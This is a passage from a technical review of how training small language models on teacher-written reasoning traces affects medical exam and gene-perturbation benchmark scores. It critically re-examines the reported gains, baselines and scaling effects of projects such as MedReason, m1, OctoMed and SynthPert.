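MedReason provides the most direct comparison between two sets of traces, because Wu and colleagues trained the same students on their own set and on the HuatuoGPT-o1 set. Each student made three passes through the traces. Over eight tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.2% with MedReason's traces and 49.9% with HuatuoGPT-o1's. Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, rose from 36.1% to 44.7% with MedReason's traces and to 42.1% with HuatuoGPT-o1's.

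The HuatuoGPT-o1 traces did better for the Llama student on MedQA (70.2% against 68.4%) and slightly better on MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. MedReason's lead comes from the other tests and depends on which tests are included. The average counts Medbullets twice, once with four answer options and once with five. It also gives the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions by specialists, the same weight as the other tests, though it appears to have 103 questions, judging by the scores. On that test, Mistral went from 15 correct answers to 25 with the MedReason traces and stayed at 15 with the HuatuoGPT-o1 traces. Without it, MedReason's lead on Mistral shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.6.

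Baseline scores are also less certain than they look. Wu and colleagues report 48.7% for the base Llama model on four-option Medbullets in one table and 43.2% in another, so the gain from training is either 8.8 or 14.3 points. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two trace sets, which uses only the trained scores.

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on their traces without the quality filter, which about a quarter of the traces fail. This added about 12,000 traces, most of them flawed, and lowered the student's average over six tests from 55.0% to 53.9%.

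They also started from HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had already been trained on 20,000 traces and with reinforcement learning, and trained it on all 32,682 of their own traces, which came from the same teacher. The average rose 1.4 points, from 55.9% to 57.3%, but the MedQA score fell from 72.6% to 71.8%.

DeepSeek trained its distilled 8B model on 800,000 general samples from R1. Before any medical training, the model averaged 44.8% on the six tests, against 48.0% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues found a similar deficit on a different set of tests (53.9% against 59.0%). On this evidence, a very large number of traces from other fields gave a small student no advantage in medicine. Training on MedReason's traces then raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.7 points on a group of four harder clinical tests and by 3.5 on four common ones. Its score fell on only one of the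 eight, PubMedQA, by 0.9 points.

### MedS3: a student that writes its own traces

MedS3 begins with about 8,000 items, up to 500 from each of 16 medical datasets. Besides exam questions, the tasks include matching health claims to explanations, extracting drug doses from text and choosing a diagnosis from a list. The student model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes its own traces using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds many partial solutions and mostly extends the promising ones.

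1. The model writes three candidates for the next reasoning step.
2. To value a step, the program makes the model jump straight to an answer from that point several times. If two of five quick answers match the key, the step is worth 0.4.
3. The program updates the values of the earlier steps on the same path.
4. It then picks the next step to extend, favouring high values but adding a bonus for steps it has rarely visited.
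5. When a path ends in the right answer, it becomes a training trace.

This produced 24,441 traces, about three per item, and the student model trained on them for one epoch. GPT-4o contributed only the worked example in the prompt. The answer key guides the search, as in HuatuoGPT-o1.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a second copy of the model as a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace for correctness. At test time the student generates 12 or 16 answers to a question, and the system adds up the reward model's scores for each distinct answer and picks the one with the highest total. They report the effects of these components separately.

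| Configuration | MedQA | DDXPlus | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 61.5 | 19.0 | 59.0 |
| Trained on its own traces, one answer | 65.9 | 51.7 | 62.7 |
| Same, majority vote over 16 answers | 70.9 | 57.0 | 67.9 |
| Same, reward model chooses | 71.9 | 65.2 | 73.2 |

The paper's headline gain is 13.07 points over "the base model", which here means the older Llama 3 8B. The gain over Llama-3.1-8B, the model that was fine-tuned, is 14.3 points. Fine-tuning on traces added 3.7 of these points, and sampling many answers from the fine-tuned model and choosing among them by voting added the other 10.6. The paper did not apply voting to the untrained model, so it is unknown how much that model would also have gained from it.

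Most of the 3.7-point gain comes from one test, DDXPlus, which asks the model to pick a diagnosis from a fixed list. The student's score there rose by almost 33 points, while the traces raised the average over the other ten tests by only 0.8 points. Some of the DDXPlus gain may come from the student learning to use the list's terms. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the untrained model answers "bronchogenic carcinoma", or lung cancer, for a smoker who coughs up blood. This is a sensible answer, but the list uses the term "pulmonary neoplasm", so the model gets no credit. The trained student picks the listed term.

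The average also gives the drug-dose test as much weight as the whole of MedQA, although the drug-dose scores fit a set of only 23 questions. On a set that size, the full system's rise from 73.9% to 95.7% is five more correct answers.

Jiang and colleagues also ran HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on their eleven tests. It averaged 57.7%, slightly below the Llama model that Chen and colleagues had built it from. It did much better than Llama on DDXPlus and on questions from biomedical papers, but scored only 24.6% on matching health claims to explanations, compared with Llama's 61.8%. Either the exam-style training damaged skills it didn't cover, or the automatic marking, which looks for the phrase "The answer is", failed to recognise some of the model's answers. On a five-option version of MedQA it led Llama by 1.0 point, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured a lead of 13.9 points.

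### Later projects and newer base models

Later projects also trained on traces before reinforcement learning, but changed the details of each stage. *Fleming-R1* (2025) uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the teacher, which is given the correct answer and writes short, logically ordered traces. Training on these traces is a "cold start" that gives the student a reasoning style before reinforcement learning begins. *MedCEG* (2025) changes the reward to score both the final answer and whether the reasoning covers the important evidence, links it correctly and forms a complete chain.

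The two most recent projects focus on the quality of the traces. In *MedThink*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary distillation passes on superficial answer patterns and loses the structured reasoning that diagnosis needs, so they have the teacher correct the student's reasoning. In *MedCoach*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a teacher's traces are often redundant and noisy. They add a coach that splits hard questions into simpler ones. The student trains on those first, with facts from a medical knowledge graph to keep the steps accurate, then trains on long traces, and finally practises telling a correct use of a fact from a subtly wrong one. They report notable improvements over existing methods on several benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't show how much any of the methods adds to an untrained student.

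That second quantity matters less as base models improve. The early results used student models from 2023 and 2024, and in the same tables some newer models already beat older, specially trained ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B, from 2023, gained 8.6 points from 32,682 traces and reached 44.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, scored 45.8% with no medical training. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on their seven tests, where OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, averaged 51.4% and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.4% without medical training.

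The small models of late 2025 and 2026 have now passed the HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedS3 students, but the early papers predate them and so don't report by how much. The early results do show that the gain on one student is a poor guide to the gain on another. The MedReason traces added 8.6 points to Mistral, 5.4 to Llama and 1.4 to a Llama that Chen and colleagues had already trained, and a stronger student may well gain less from the same GPT-4o text.

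## How medical gains change from one thousand traces to millions

Most medical projects trained a student model on only one set of traces, so their results can't show what a larger or smaller set would have done. For m1, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 traces they had selected, and separately on all 23,493 that had passed their checks. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on the smaller set. The Lancet and NEJM rows in the table are for questions built from case reports in those journals.

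| Test | 7B, untrained | 7B, 1,000 traces | 7B, 23,493 traces | 32B, untrained | 32B, 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 56.6 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| MedQA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| PubMedQA | 71.3 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 77.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 61.2 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 74.7 | 76.9 |
| GPQA, medical | 42.6 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| Lancet | 61.2 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 66.0 | 70.2 |
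| Medbullets, four options | 46.8 | 58.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 73.7 |
| Medbullets, five options | 40.6 | 52.0 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 67.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 12.2 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 13.9 | 25.5 |
| NEJM | 59.0 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 73.1 |
| Average | 51.3 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 68.2 |

The first 1,000 traces raised the 7B student's average by 6.5 points, and the next 22,493 added 2.6 points. Telling the untrained model to think step by step brought its average to 53.4%, so about 4.4 of the first 6.5 points required training.

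Most of the gain on MedQA's patient cases came from the first 1,000 traces, which added 9.5 points, while the rest added 4.8. On MedMCQA's recall questions, the first 1,000 added only 1.7 points and the rest added 4.3. Perhaps a small set teaches the student how to work through a case and a large one adds facts. But about 94% of the added traces came from MedMCQA, so the later gain there may instead reflect far more practice on that exam's topics and wording. MedXpertQA supplied no training questions, though, and scores on it rose almost as much from the added traces (3.5 points) as from the first 1,000 (4.1).

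The PubMedQA score instead fell by 1.7 points. Both training sets contain the same 28 PubMedQA questions, which make up 2.8% of the small set and 0.1% of the large one. The smaller share may have left the student model less well trained to answer yes, no or maybe from an abstract. But both this fall, about 17 questions in 1,000, and the fall in the Lancet score, about seven questions in 412, could be due to chance.

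The 32B student gained 7.6 points from the same 1,000 traces, compared with 0.3 from prompting alone, and its MedXpertQA score nearly doubled. Before any training it scored 60.7%, slightly more than the 7B student reached after 23,493 traces, so a group that could run the larger model would have gained as much by switching to it as by generating all those traces. Huang and colleagues did not train the 32B student on the full set, so these results don't show whether its gains would also have flattened out.

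### Why longer thinking stopped helping

Huang and colleagues also varied the thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens a student could write before it had to answer, from 128 to 8,192. Accuracy rose with the budget up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell. They also tried budget forcing, a method from the s1 project that replaces the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" each time the student produces it, so that the student continues thinking. This often leads a model to catch its own mistakes in mathematics, but on the medical tests it helped very little and turned some right answers into wrong ones.

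The m1 paper attributes this to missing medical knowledge. One question depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B student trained on 1,000 traces wrote the longest reasoning of the three m1 models and still answered incorrectly because it lacked that fact. The 7B student trained on 23,493 traces and the 32B student both answered correctly after a fairly short trace. In another case, a student first gave the right answer, was forced to think again, recalled something false and changed its answer. Longer reasoning can help a model catch a calculation error by redoing the calculation, but it can't supply an anatomical fact the model lacks.

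The examples are convincing, but Huang and colleagues chose them to illustrate the point, and the students' training is another possible cause. Few m1 traces exceed 3,000 tokens, whereas most of s1's mathematics traces run from 5,000 to 10,000. A student that has to write 8,000 tokens about a medical question is doing something it was never trained to do. Huang and colleagues did not try training on longer medical traces, which would help to separate the two explanations.

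Ferrazzi and colleagues similarly concluded, after doctors reviewed their models' outputs, that limited medical knowledge was the main bottleneck. Two doctors first examined 20 questions that the best student had answered wrongly and identified three kinds of error: ignoring information in the question, lacking or misremembering medical facts, and faulty logic. Eleven doctors then reviewed 75 more outputs in their native languages, one doctor to each output. Some of the examples are harder to classify. In one, the student focused on a single detail and neglected the rest of the patient's history, which looks at least as much like poor reasoning as a missing fact.

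### The gain per doubling

Projects use very different set sizes, so it helps to ask how many points a student gains each time the number of traces doubles. If the score rises from $s_1$ with $n_1$ traces to $s_2$ with $n_2$ traces, the gain per doubling is

$$g = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\log_2(n_2/n_1)}$$

The m1 7B student gained 2.6 points when its training set grew from 1,000 to 23,493 traces, or about 0.6 points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings. Huang and colleagues also trained the same student on differently selected sets of both sizes, and those runs give between 0.5 and 0.8 points per doubling, depending on which two runs are compared. In one of them, what appears to be the same set of 23,493 traces gave an average of 58.8% instead of 60.3%, a difference of more than half the 2.6-point gain.

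*MedVerse* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind HuatuoGPT-o1) tested five training-set sizes. Its teacher, GPT-5.1, wrote answer-visible traces from knowledge-graph chains, as in MedReason, but each trace opens with a plan that lists the reasoning steps and which depend on which. The student writes the independent steps in parallel, for instance one line of argument for each possible diagnosis, and then combines them. To allow this, the group changed the student's attention, the mechanism through which each new token draws on earlier ones, so that parallel steps can't draw on each other.

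The full set has 13,904 traces. Chen, Yang and colleagues don't say which student model they used to plot scores against the number of traces, but the final score on that curve matches the 39.3% they report for Qwen2.5-7B. That model averaged 34.5% on the same five tests before training on the traces.

| Traces | Average score | Difference from untrained | Gain per doubling since the previous size |
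|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.2 | −5.3 | |
| 2,000 | 32.5 | −2.0 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 37.5 | +3.0 | 3.8 |
| 8,000 | 38.7 | +4.2 | 1.8 |
| 13,904 | 39.2 | +4.7 | 0.6 |

The student model scored lower after training on 1,000 or 2,000 traces than it did untrained. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe the method as exceptionally data-efficient because 5,000 traces reach over 95% of the final score, but the untrained model already reaches 88% of it. Training on 5,000 traces brings 3.0 points of the total 4.7-point gain. They also say that performance has not levelled off at 14,000 traces. It is still rising, but by then each doubling of the number of traces adds about a sixth of what it added between 2,000 and 5,000.

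The m1 and MedVerse curves differ so much at low trace counts mainly because the students were learning different things. An m1 trace is ordinary running text, which Qwen2.5 can already write, so 1,000 examples were enough to move it towards longer reasoning. A MedVerse student has to learn a plan format with numbered dependencies and work with an altered attention mechanism. Until it can do both, it will probably do badly on questions it could have answered before. The steep middle of the MedVerse curve would then mostly reflect the student learning the format.

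The amount of training differed too. Huang and colleagues updated the student's weights after every 16 examples and made five passes, or about 310 updates for 1,000 traces. Chen, Yang and colleagues used batches of 128 and three passes. Their student got about 330 updates from the full MedVerse set, roughly as many as the smallest m1 run, and only about 24 from 1,000 traces if they kept those settings for the smaller sets. MedVerse's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times lower. Some of the apparent effect of more data is therefore probably an effect of more training, and the 1,000-trace MedVerse student might have done better with more passes.

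Selection explains less, because even 1,000 randomly chosen traces left the m1 student 3.5 points above its untrained score.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also trained the 7B student on the same 13,904 examples with standard attention and had it write its steps one after another. It averaged 36.9%, so only about half of the 4.9-point gain came from the content of the traces, and the rest came from the parallel method. The training set draws partly on MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are also used in the evaluation, so some contamination is possible.

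Beyond about 8,000 traces, doubling the training set added about 0.6 points in both projects. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the averages cover different tests and m1 has no measurements between its two sizes.

### ReasonMed: 370,000 traces

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ReasonMed, which has about 16 times as many traces as m1's larger set. They kept the number of traces fixed but varied the training text and the number of training passes. Each record has a long trace and a short summary of it written by GPT-4o-mini, and they trained separate students on the summaries, on the traces and on both together.

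| Training text | Score after one pass | Score after three passes | Tokens written per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 64.8 | 67.0 | 225 |
| Traces only | 67.8 | 69.1 | 555 |
| Traces and summaries | 67.7 | 69.6 | 626 |

The long traces added 2.6 points beyond the summaries, and two more passes added about 2 points. On 16 GPUs, the summary-only student took around 9 hours to train and the full one took about 28.

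The main results table has no row for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, so the gain from 370,000 traces is unknown. A baseline score from another paper can't be substituted, because the papers ran the tests differently. For example, Huang and colleagues measured HuatuoGPT-o1-7B at 71.6% on MedQA and 63.5% on MedMCQA, while Sun and colleagues measured the same model at 68.4% and 57.5%. Because both groups tested HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, their results can still be roughly compared through it.

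| Student | Lead over HuatuoGPT-o1-7B on MedQA | Lead on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| m1, 7B, 23,493 traces | +4.3 | −0.9 |
| ReasonMed, 7B, 370,000 traces | −1.5 | +7.6 |

By this measure, the student trained on the much larger set was no better on patient cases. It was much better on MedMCQA, which supplied nearly all of the set's questions.

Sun and colleagues report that their ReasonMed student beat the best earlier model of its size by 4.2 points overall. About one of those points comes from PubMedQA and is doubtful. The table lists 1,000 PubMedQA questions, but the error margin on the student's score (82.0 ± 5.5) fits a test of about 50, and the margin on HuatuoGPT-o1's score (74.6 ± 2.0) fits about 500. The overall average still gives both scores the weight of 1,000 questions. ReasonMed's training questions also include the 50 in PubMedQA's validation set, so the student had already seen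 the test questions if those are the 50 it was tested on.

### Half a million multilingual traces

Ferrazzi and colleagues report fine-tuning on only a small part of their 500,000 traces, 5,837 from MedMCQA and 5,594 from MedQA in each language. They favoured MedQA and questions that need reasoning rather than recall. Fine-tuning raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.0 points and Qwen3-8B by 2.7, averaged over three tests in three languages. The baseline was each model before fine-tuning, with two similar solved questions in its prompt, which is harder to beat than the same model given only the question.

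The group used the rest of the 500,000 as a library, looking up the two training questions most similar to each test question and adding them to the prompt with their traces. Without any training, Qwen3-8B reached 67.5% this way, compared with 63.0% after fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 59.0%, compared with 57.6%. The traces seem to have helped partly by supplying relevant facts. When the group chose the two examples at random, nine models still gained an average of 4.7 points on MedQA, so the style of reasoning helped as well. On MedExpQA, which contributed no training questions, fine-tuning gained 4.8 points and the library 1.8.

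The group also compared training Llama-3.1-8B on one language at a time with training it on all three together. The average rose from 56.7% to 57.6%. Tripling the number of traces is about 1.6 doublings, so the gain per doubling is again about 0.6 percentage points, although most of the extra traces were for the same questions in translation.

Ferrazzi and colleagues also fine-tuned both 8B students on the MedReason, m1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 traces, using each project's published code and settings. Their own traces gave larger gains on every test and in every language, except that the HuatuoGPT-o1 traces did better with Qwen3-8B on MedMCQA and MedQA. The other sets exist only in English, and two-thirds of the tests were in Italian or Spanish, so the comparison favours their multilingual set. Their strongest configuration, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with two traces in its prompt, beat the HuatuoGPT-o1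 model itself by 7 points over the three languages but by only 1.7 in English.

Trace counts also don't measure how much text a dataset contains. The Wikipedia set has about half again as many traces as the m1 set (34,293 against 23,493), but its traces are much shorter, so it has less than a third as many words (7.8 million against 26.4 million).

### OctoMed: eight million traces

The largest set, from *OctoMed* (Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has 8,095,571 traces, with 4.4 million for text questions and 3.7 million for questions about medical images such as scans and tissue slides. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the text traces and GPT-4o wrote the image traces. The student was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 that also reads images.

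The eight million traces cover 1.8 million different questions, because the group asked the teacher each question 16 times and kept the traces whose answers matched the key. That would mean about 29 million traces before filtering, unless some questions were asked fewer times.

The researchers chose a limit of 16 correct traces per question after an experiment on MedQA alone. They trained the student model on MedQA's roughly 10,000 training questions with at most one, four or 16 correct traces for each, and tested it after every pass through the data. Its best score was 75.2% with one trace per question and 85.0% with up to 16. The training set grew from roughly 10,000 traces to at most 160,000, which is up to four doublings, with a gain of about 2.5 points for each.

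Ossowski and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the traces. But each student made three passes through its traces, so the student with 16 traces per question also did 16 times as much training. The two effects are hard to separate in their results, where four traces per question and one pass gave 76.5%, about the same as one trace and three passes. To isolate the effect of variety, they would have had to train the one-trace student for dozens of passes, which might well have led it to memorise the traces.

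A second comparison covers a much wider range. To test whether reasoning helps, the group trained two students on the same 100,000 examples, one with traces and one with answers only. The table compares them with the untrained student and the final OctoMed model.

| Training | Five text tests | Four image-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 37.2 |
| 100,000 examples, answers only | 29.2 | 23.1 |
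| 100,000 examples with traces | 52.2 | 38.2 |
| 8.1 million examples with traces | 67.8 | 50.4 |

The student trained on answers alone learned to reply immediately, and it did far worse than the untrained model on multi-step questions. But it did slightly better than the student trained on traces (65.5% against 63.3%) at classifying images, such as grading eye disease from a photograph.

OctoMed's text average rose by 15.6 points between 100,000 and 8.1 million traces, or about 2.5 points for each of the 6.3 doublings. This is four times the m1 rate, even though the m1 and MedVerse results suggest very little gain at these sizes. The student also gained 17.5 points on the health questions in MMLU-Pro, so the rise isn't confined to exams that supplied training questions. Part of the difference from m1 may come from training time, if the 100,000-example students made fewer passes, and part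 from the 100,000-example student's low score of 52.2%, which left more room to improve. The m1 student had also seen only one trace per question, and only for questions that two Qwen models had got wrong. Whatever the reasons, a flat curve at 23,000 traces doesn't mean that a 7B model has learned all it can. The finished OctoMed student closed about 70% of the gap between its untrained score and that of DeepSeek-R1, its teacher on text.

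Selecting questions mattered less at this scale. The group tried three ways of removing questions that were too easy or too hard. Early in training, all three improved results on PMC-VQA, a test of multiple-choice questions about figures from biomedical papers. The student trained on unfiltered questions later caught up, so the group kept all the questions. Careful filtering seems to save training time when data are plentiful and to affect the final score mainly when the set is small.

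### LiteMedCoT-VL: 152,601 explanations for a 2B student

In *LiteMedCoT-VL*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller student, the two-billion-weight Qwen3-VL-2B, on image questions. The teacher, the 235B model from the same family, wrote an explanation, averaging 147 words, for 152,601 of the 152,603 training questions in PMC-VQA, and the student made a single pass through them. The group could train on one consumer graphics card because they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

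The student model's score on the 2,000 test questions rose 16.2 points, from 48.7% to 64.9%, and results from intermediate students show where the gain came from.

| Student | Score | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7 | |
| Trained on answers | 54.2 | +5.5 |
| Trained with the figure captions as well | 60.5 | +6.3 |
| Trained on the teacher's explanations as well | 64.9 | +4.4 |

So the teacher's reasoning accounts for a little over a quarter of the headline gain. Some of the rest may not reflect medical skill. The right answer is B or C in 73.5% of the training questions, and the student trained on answers alone was right 71.6% of the time when the answer was C but only 31.1% when it was D. (The paper doesn't name the student behind these figures, but they average 54.2%.) Ma and colleagues warn that the gain from captions may also partly reflect shortcuts, because captions in PMC-VQA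 can give away the answer.

The student writes no reasoning during the test. The test program picks whichever of the four answer letters the student rates as the most likely next token. The 4.4-point gain therefore comes from changes that training on the explanations made to the student's weights. In m1, by contrast, the gain depended on writing a long trace before answering. Ma and colleagues trained each student only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also did not test whether the trained student still relies on the image. Before this training, the model scored 32.9% without seeing any images, compared with 25% for random guessing.

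## Biology: predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Much of the comparable work in biology takes its answer keys from laboratory experiments, whereas the medical projects took theirs from exams. Researchers silence one gene in a dish of cells and measure which other genes become more or less active, meaning the cells make more or less RNA from them. The student model gets a cell type, a silenced gene and a second gene, and has to predict whether the second gene's activity rises, falls or stays the same. A good predictor would spare biologists many slow and expensive experiments.

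Several projects use the PerturbQA benchmark, built from experiments on four human cell lines: K562 and Jurkat (from leukaemias), HepG2 (from a liver cancer) and RPE1 (from the retina). It has 614,479 questions about whether a gene changed, and the gene did change in only 84,550 of them (14%). A program that always answered "unchanged" would be right 86% of the time. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the shares of rising, falling and unchanged genes that a model gets right, so the same program would score 33%.

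### SynthPert: 14,000 explained experiments

Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues trained a student model called SynthPert in four steps (*Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces for Cellular Perturbation*, 2025).

1. OpenAI's o4-mini receives a question together with the outcome of the experiment, and explains the outcome from what the genes do. It may also reply that it doesn't know.
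2. Another strong model, the critic, grades the biology and logic of the explanation on a five-step scale from "terrible" to "excellent".
3. The group discards every explanation graded below "excellent".
4. The student, the 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, trains on the remaining traces, about 14,000.

These are answer-visible traces, and each one gives the student a laboratory result. Phillips and colleagues describe the 14,000 traces as 2% of the potential training data, but they are closer to 3% of the roughly 461,000 questions in the training split. They don't report how many traces o4-mini wrote, so the critic's rejection rate is unknown. The reported 50 passes are doubtful, because completing them in the reported 1.5 hours on one GPU would mean training on about 130 traces a second, far faster than one such card can train an 8B model.

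The main results use AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen changed gene a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. SynthPert answers with a label and not a graded score, and the group counted both "up" and "down" as "changed". For yes-or-no answers, AUROC reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of changed genes flagged} + \text{share of unchanged genes left unflagged})$$

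so always answering "unchanged" scores only 0.5.

| Method | K562 | RPE1 | HepG2 | Jurkat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMMER, an earlier method that looks up similar experiments | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Student trained on outcomes without explanations | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SynthPert | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

SynthPert scored 0.11 to 0.19 higher than the outcome-trained student, a large lead that the imbalance between changed and unchanged genes can't explain. It was also better at telling rises from falls among genes known to have changed (0.65 to 0.73, against 0.47 to 0.55).

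The comparison model is suspiciously weak, however. About 86% of the genes in its training data don't change, yet it recognised only 55% of the unchanged genes in the test. Guessing at random in the training proportions would have identified about 86% of them. The test prompt may be part of the reason, because it told both students to write out their reasoning, and the comparison model had trained on answers without any. The experiment shows that training on explanations beat this particular way of training on outcomes, but a better way of training on outcomes might have closed much of the gap.

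### Whether the student beat its teacher

Phillips and colleagues also report that SynthPert "substantially surpasses" o4-mini, with 89% accuracy against 52%. The table adds the program that always answers "unchanged" and shows balanced accuracy, calculated from the published figures for each class.

| Model | Unchanged genes found | Rising genes found | Falling genes found | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
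|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unchanged" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 33% |
| Student before training | 12% | 32% | 38% | 15% | 27% |
| Student trained on outcomes | 55% | 29% | 35% | 52% | 40% |
| o4-mini, the teacher | 54% | 62% | 23% | 52% | 46% |
| SynthPert | 97% | 14% | 53% | 89% | 55% |

SynthPert's accuracy is only about three points above that of the program that always answers "unchanged". Its 37-point accuracy lead over o4-mini comes mostly from answering "unchanged" far more often, and shrinks to nine points in balanced accuracy. SynthPert is clearly better at identifying genes whose expression falls. It finds more than twice as many as o4-mini, and its "down" answers are right 52% of the time, compared with 15% for o4-mini. It finds far fewer genes whose expression rises than o4-mini does, but it is right more often when it predicts a rise.

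The student had also seen thousands of experimental results in its training traces, while o4-mini answered without any training on the task. Testing whether the student really surpassed its teacher would have required fine-tuning o4-mini on the same results, or at least putting some in its prompt.

Phillips and colleagues retrained the student on equal numbers of rising, falling and unchanged cases to check that it had not just learned that most genes don't change. The retrained student did about as well, so the gain does not come from the class proportions in the training data.

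In a harder test, SynthPert was trained on three cell lines and tested on the fourth, RPE1. It scored 87%, against 40% for the outcome-trained student and 52% for o4-mini. But 86% of RPE1 genes don't change, so SynthPert again barely beat the score from always predicting no change. In balanced accuracy, SynthPert reached 51%, o4-mini 42% and the outcome-trained student 29%, so SynthPert does seem to carry some skill over to a new cell type. The o4-mini results are less stable across tests than these scores suggest. It found 62% of rising genes in the main test but only 20% in RPE1, with no training in between.

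The traces contain errors. The group checked every sentence by hand in the traces for 17 of the student's predictions. On average, 92% of the statements were true when the prediction was right and 76% when it was wrong. One o4-mini training trace, about a gene that did not respond, ends by citing laboratory screens that found no change. As with the answer-visible medical traces, the student learns to cite evidence it has never seen. In another example, the student's trace correctly concludes that a gene's activity will fall, but its final answer is "not differentially expressed".

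### PertReason: separating outcomes from explanations

In *PertReason*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on outcomes and then added reasoning traces. They are a different group from the one behind the Meerkat models. Their data cover both drugs and silenced genes in ten cell types. The facts in the traces come from databases of gene interactions, and a language model only puts them into words.

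A program searches the databases for chains of interactions linking the silenced gene to the second gene, favouring genes that are active in that type of cell. It keeps only the chains that correctly predict the direction in which the second gene changed in the experiment. Suppose gene A inhibits gene B, and B activates gene C. Silencing A makes B more active, which raises C, so the program keeps this chain if C rose and drops it if C fell. Qwen3-4B, the same model as the student, then turns each chain into prose. This produced about 126,000 training traces, which were used alongside some 900,000 questions that had outcomes but no traces.

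| Stage of the 4B student | Balanced accuracy | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.4% | |
| Trained on outcomes | 61.3% | +24.9 |
| Trained on traces as well | 68.1% | +6.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.4% | +2.3 |

Outcomes account for almost three-quarters of the total gain, and traces for a fifth. Further training alone doesn't explain the gain from traces, because the group also continued training on outcomes alone, with matched numbers of examples or tokens, and that did worse. The gain from traces also varied by task. It was 12.6 points when a student that had seen only silenced genes in HepG2 cells had to predict drug effects there, but on pairs of genes activated together the score fell by 1.9 points.

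With no pathway information in the prompt, 46% of the trace-trained student's answers were right but gave a mechanistic chain that didn't match the reference chain from the databases. When the prompt contained candidate pathways, that share fell to 1.8%, but the student could then copy the chains from the prompt. A mismatch doesn't always mean an error, because some of the reference chains are themselves in doubt. A biologist who reviewed 160 reference chains judged 58% supported by the literature, 39% uncertain and 3% unsupported.

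OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no training on the task, scored 43.7% on a sample of the test questions, only about ten points above chance. Even a model this strong apparently can't predict most of these outcomes from its general training, which explains why the projects rely so heavily on experimental results.

### Choosing traces without experimental results

Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, tried to do without those results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48,000 PerturbQA questions without seeing the outcomes. It wrote nine traces for each, one by always choosing the likeliest next token ($r_0$) and eight with more randomness ($r_1$ to $r_8$). The group kept $r_0$ and scored how uncertain the teacher was about it:

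$$u = \frac{2}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(r_0, r_i)\bigr)\times \text{PPL}(r_0)$$

sim measures how close two traces are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and PPL is perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. If the eight traces have an average similarity of 0.9 to $r_0$ and the perplexity of $r_0$ is 1.5, the score is 0.3. If the average similarity is 0.5 and the perplexity is 2, the score is 2. The group kept the least uncertain tenth of each type of answer ("up", "down" and "unchanged"), because a single cut across all of them would have removed most of the "unchanged" ones. That left 4,800 of the about 432,000 traces that Gemini had written.

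The student was Qwen3-32B. Balanced accuracy in the table is again worked out from the published figures for each class.

| Training set | Traces | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | 27% |
| Random tenth | 4,800 | 48% | 32% |
| All traces | 48,000 | 52% | 37% |
| Least uncertain tenth | 4,800 | 57% | 49% |
| Traces made with experimental results | Not given | 62% | 63% |

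Selecting traces by uncertainty raised accuracy by 9 points over a random set of the same size and by 5 points over the full set. Almost all of the gain over the full set came from genes whose expression falls, of which the student found 55% instead of 21%. Its balanced accuracy was still 14 points below that of a student trained with experimental results.

The filter made the traces only slightly more accurate. The share with the right outcome rose from 42% to 45% according to the main text, but from 22% to 25% according to an appendix, for what appear to be the same two sets. The method also relies partly on experimental results, because the group chose the one-tenth fraction after comparing the performance of students trained on different fractions.

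The 32B student in the bottom row uses SynthPert's general approach. Its accuracy was 62%, compared with 89% for the 8B SynthPert, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 63% compared with 55%. Accuracy on this benchmark mostly measures how often a model answers "unchanged".

### rBio: a predictive model in place of experiments

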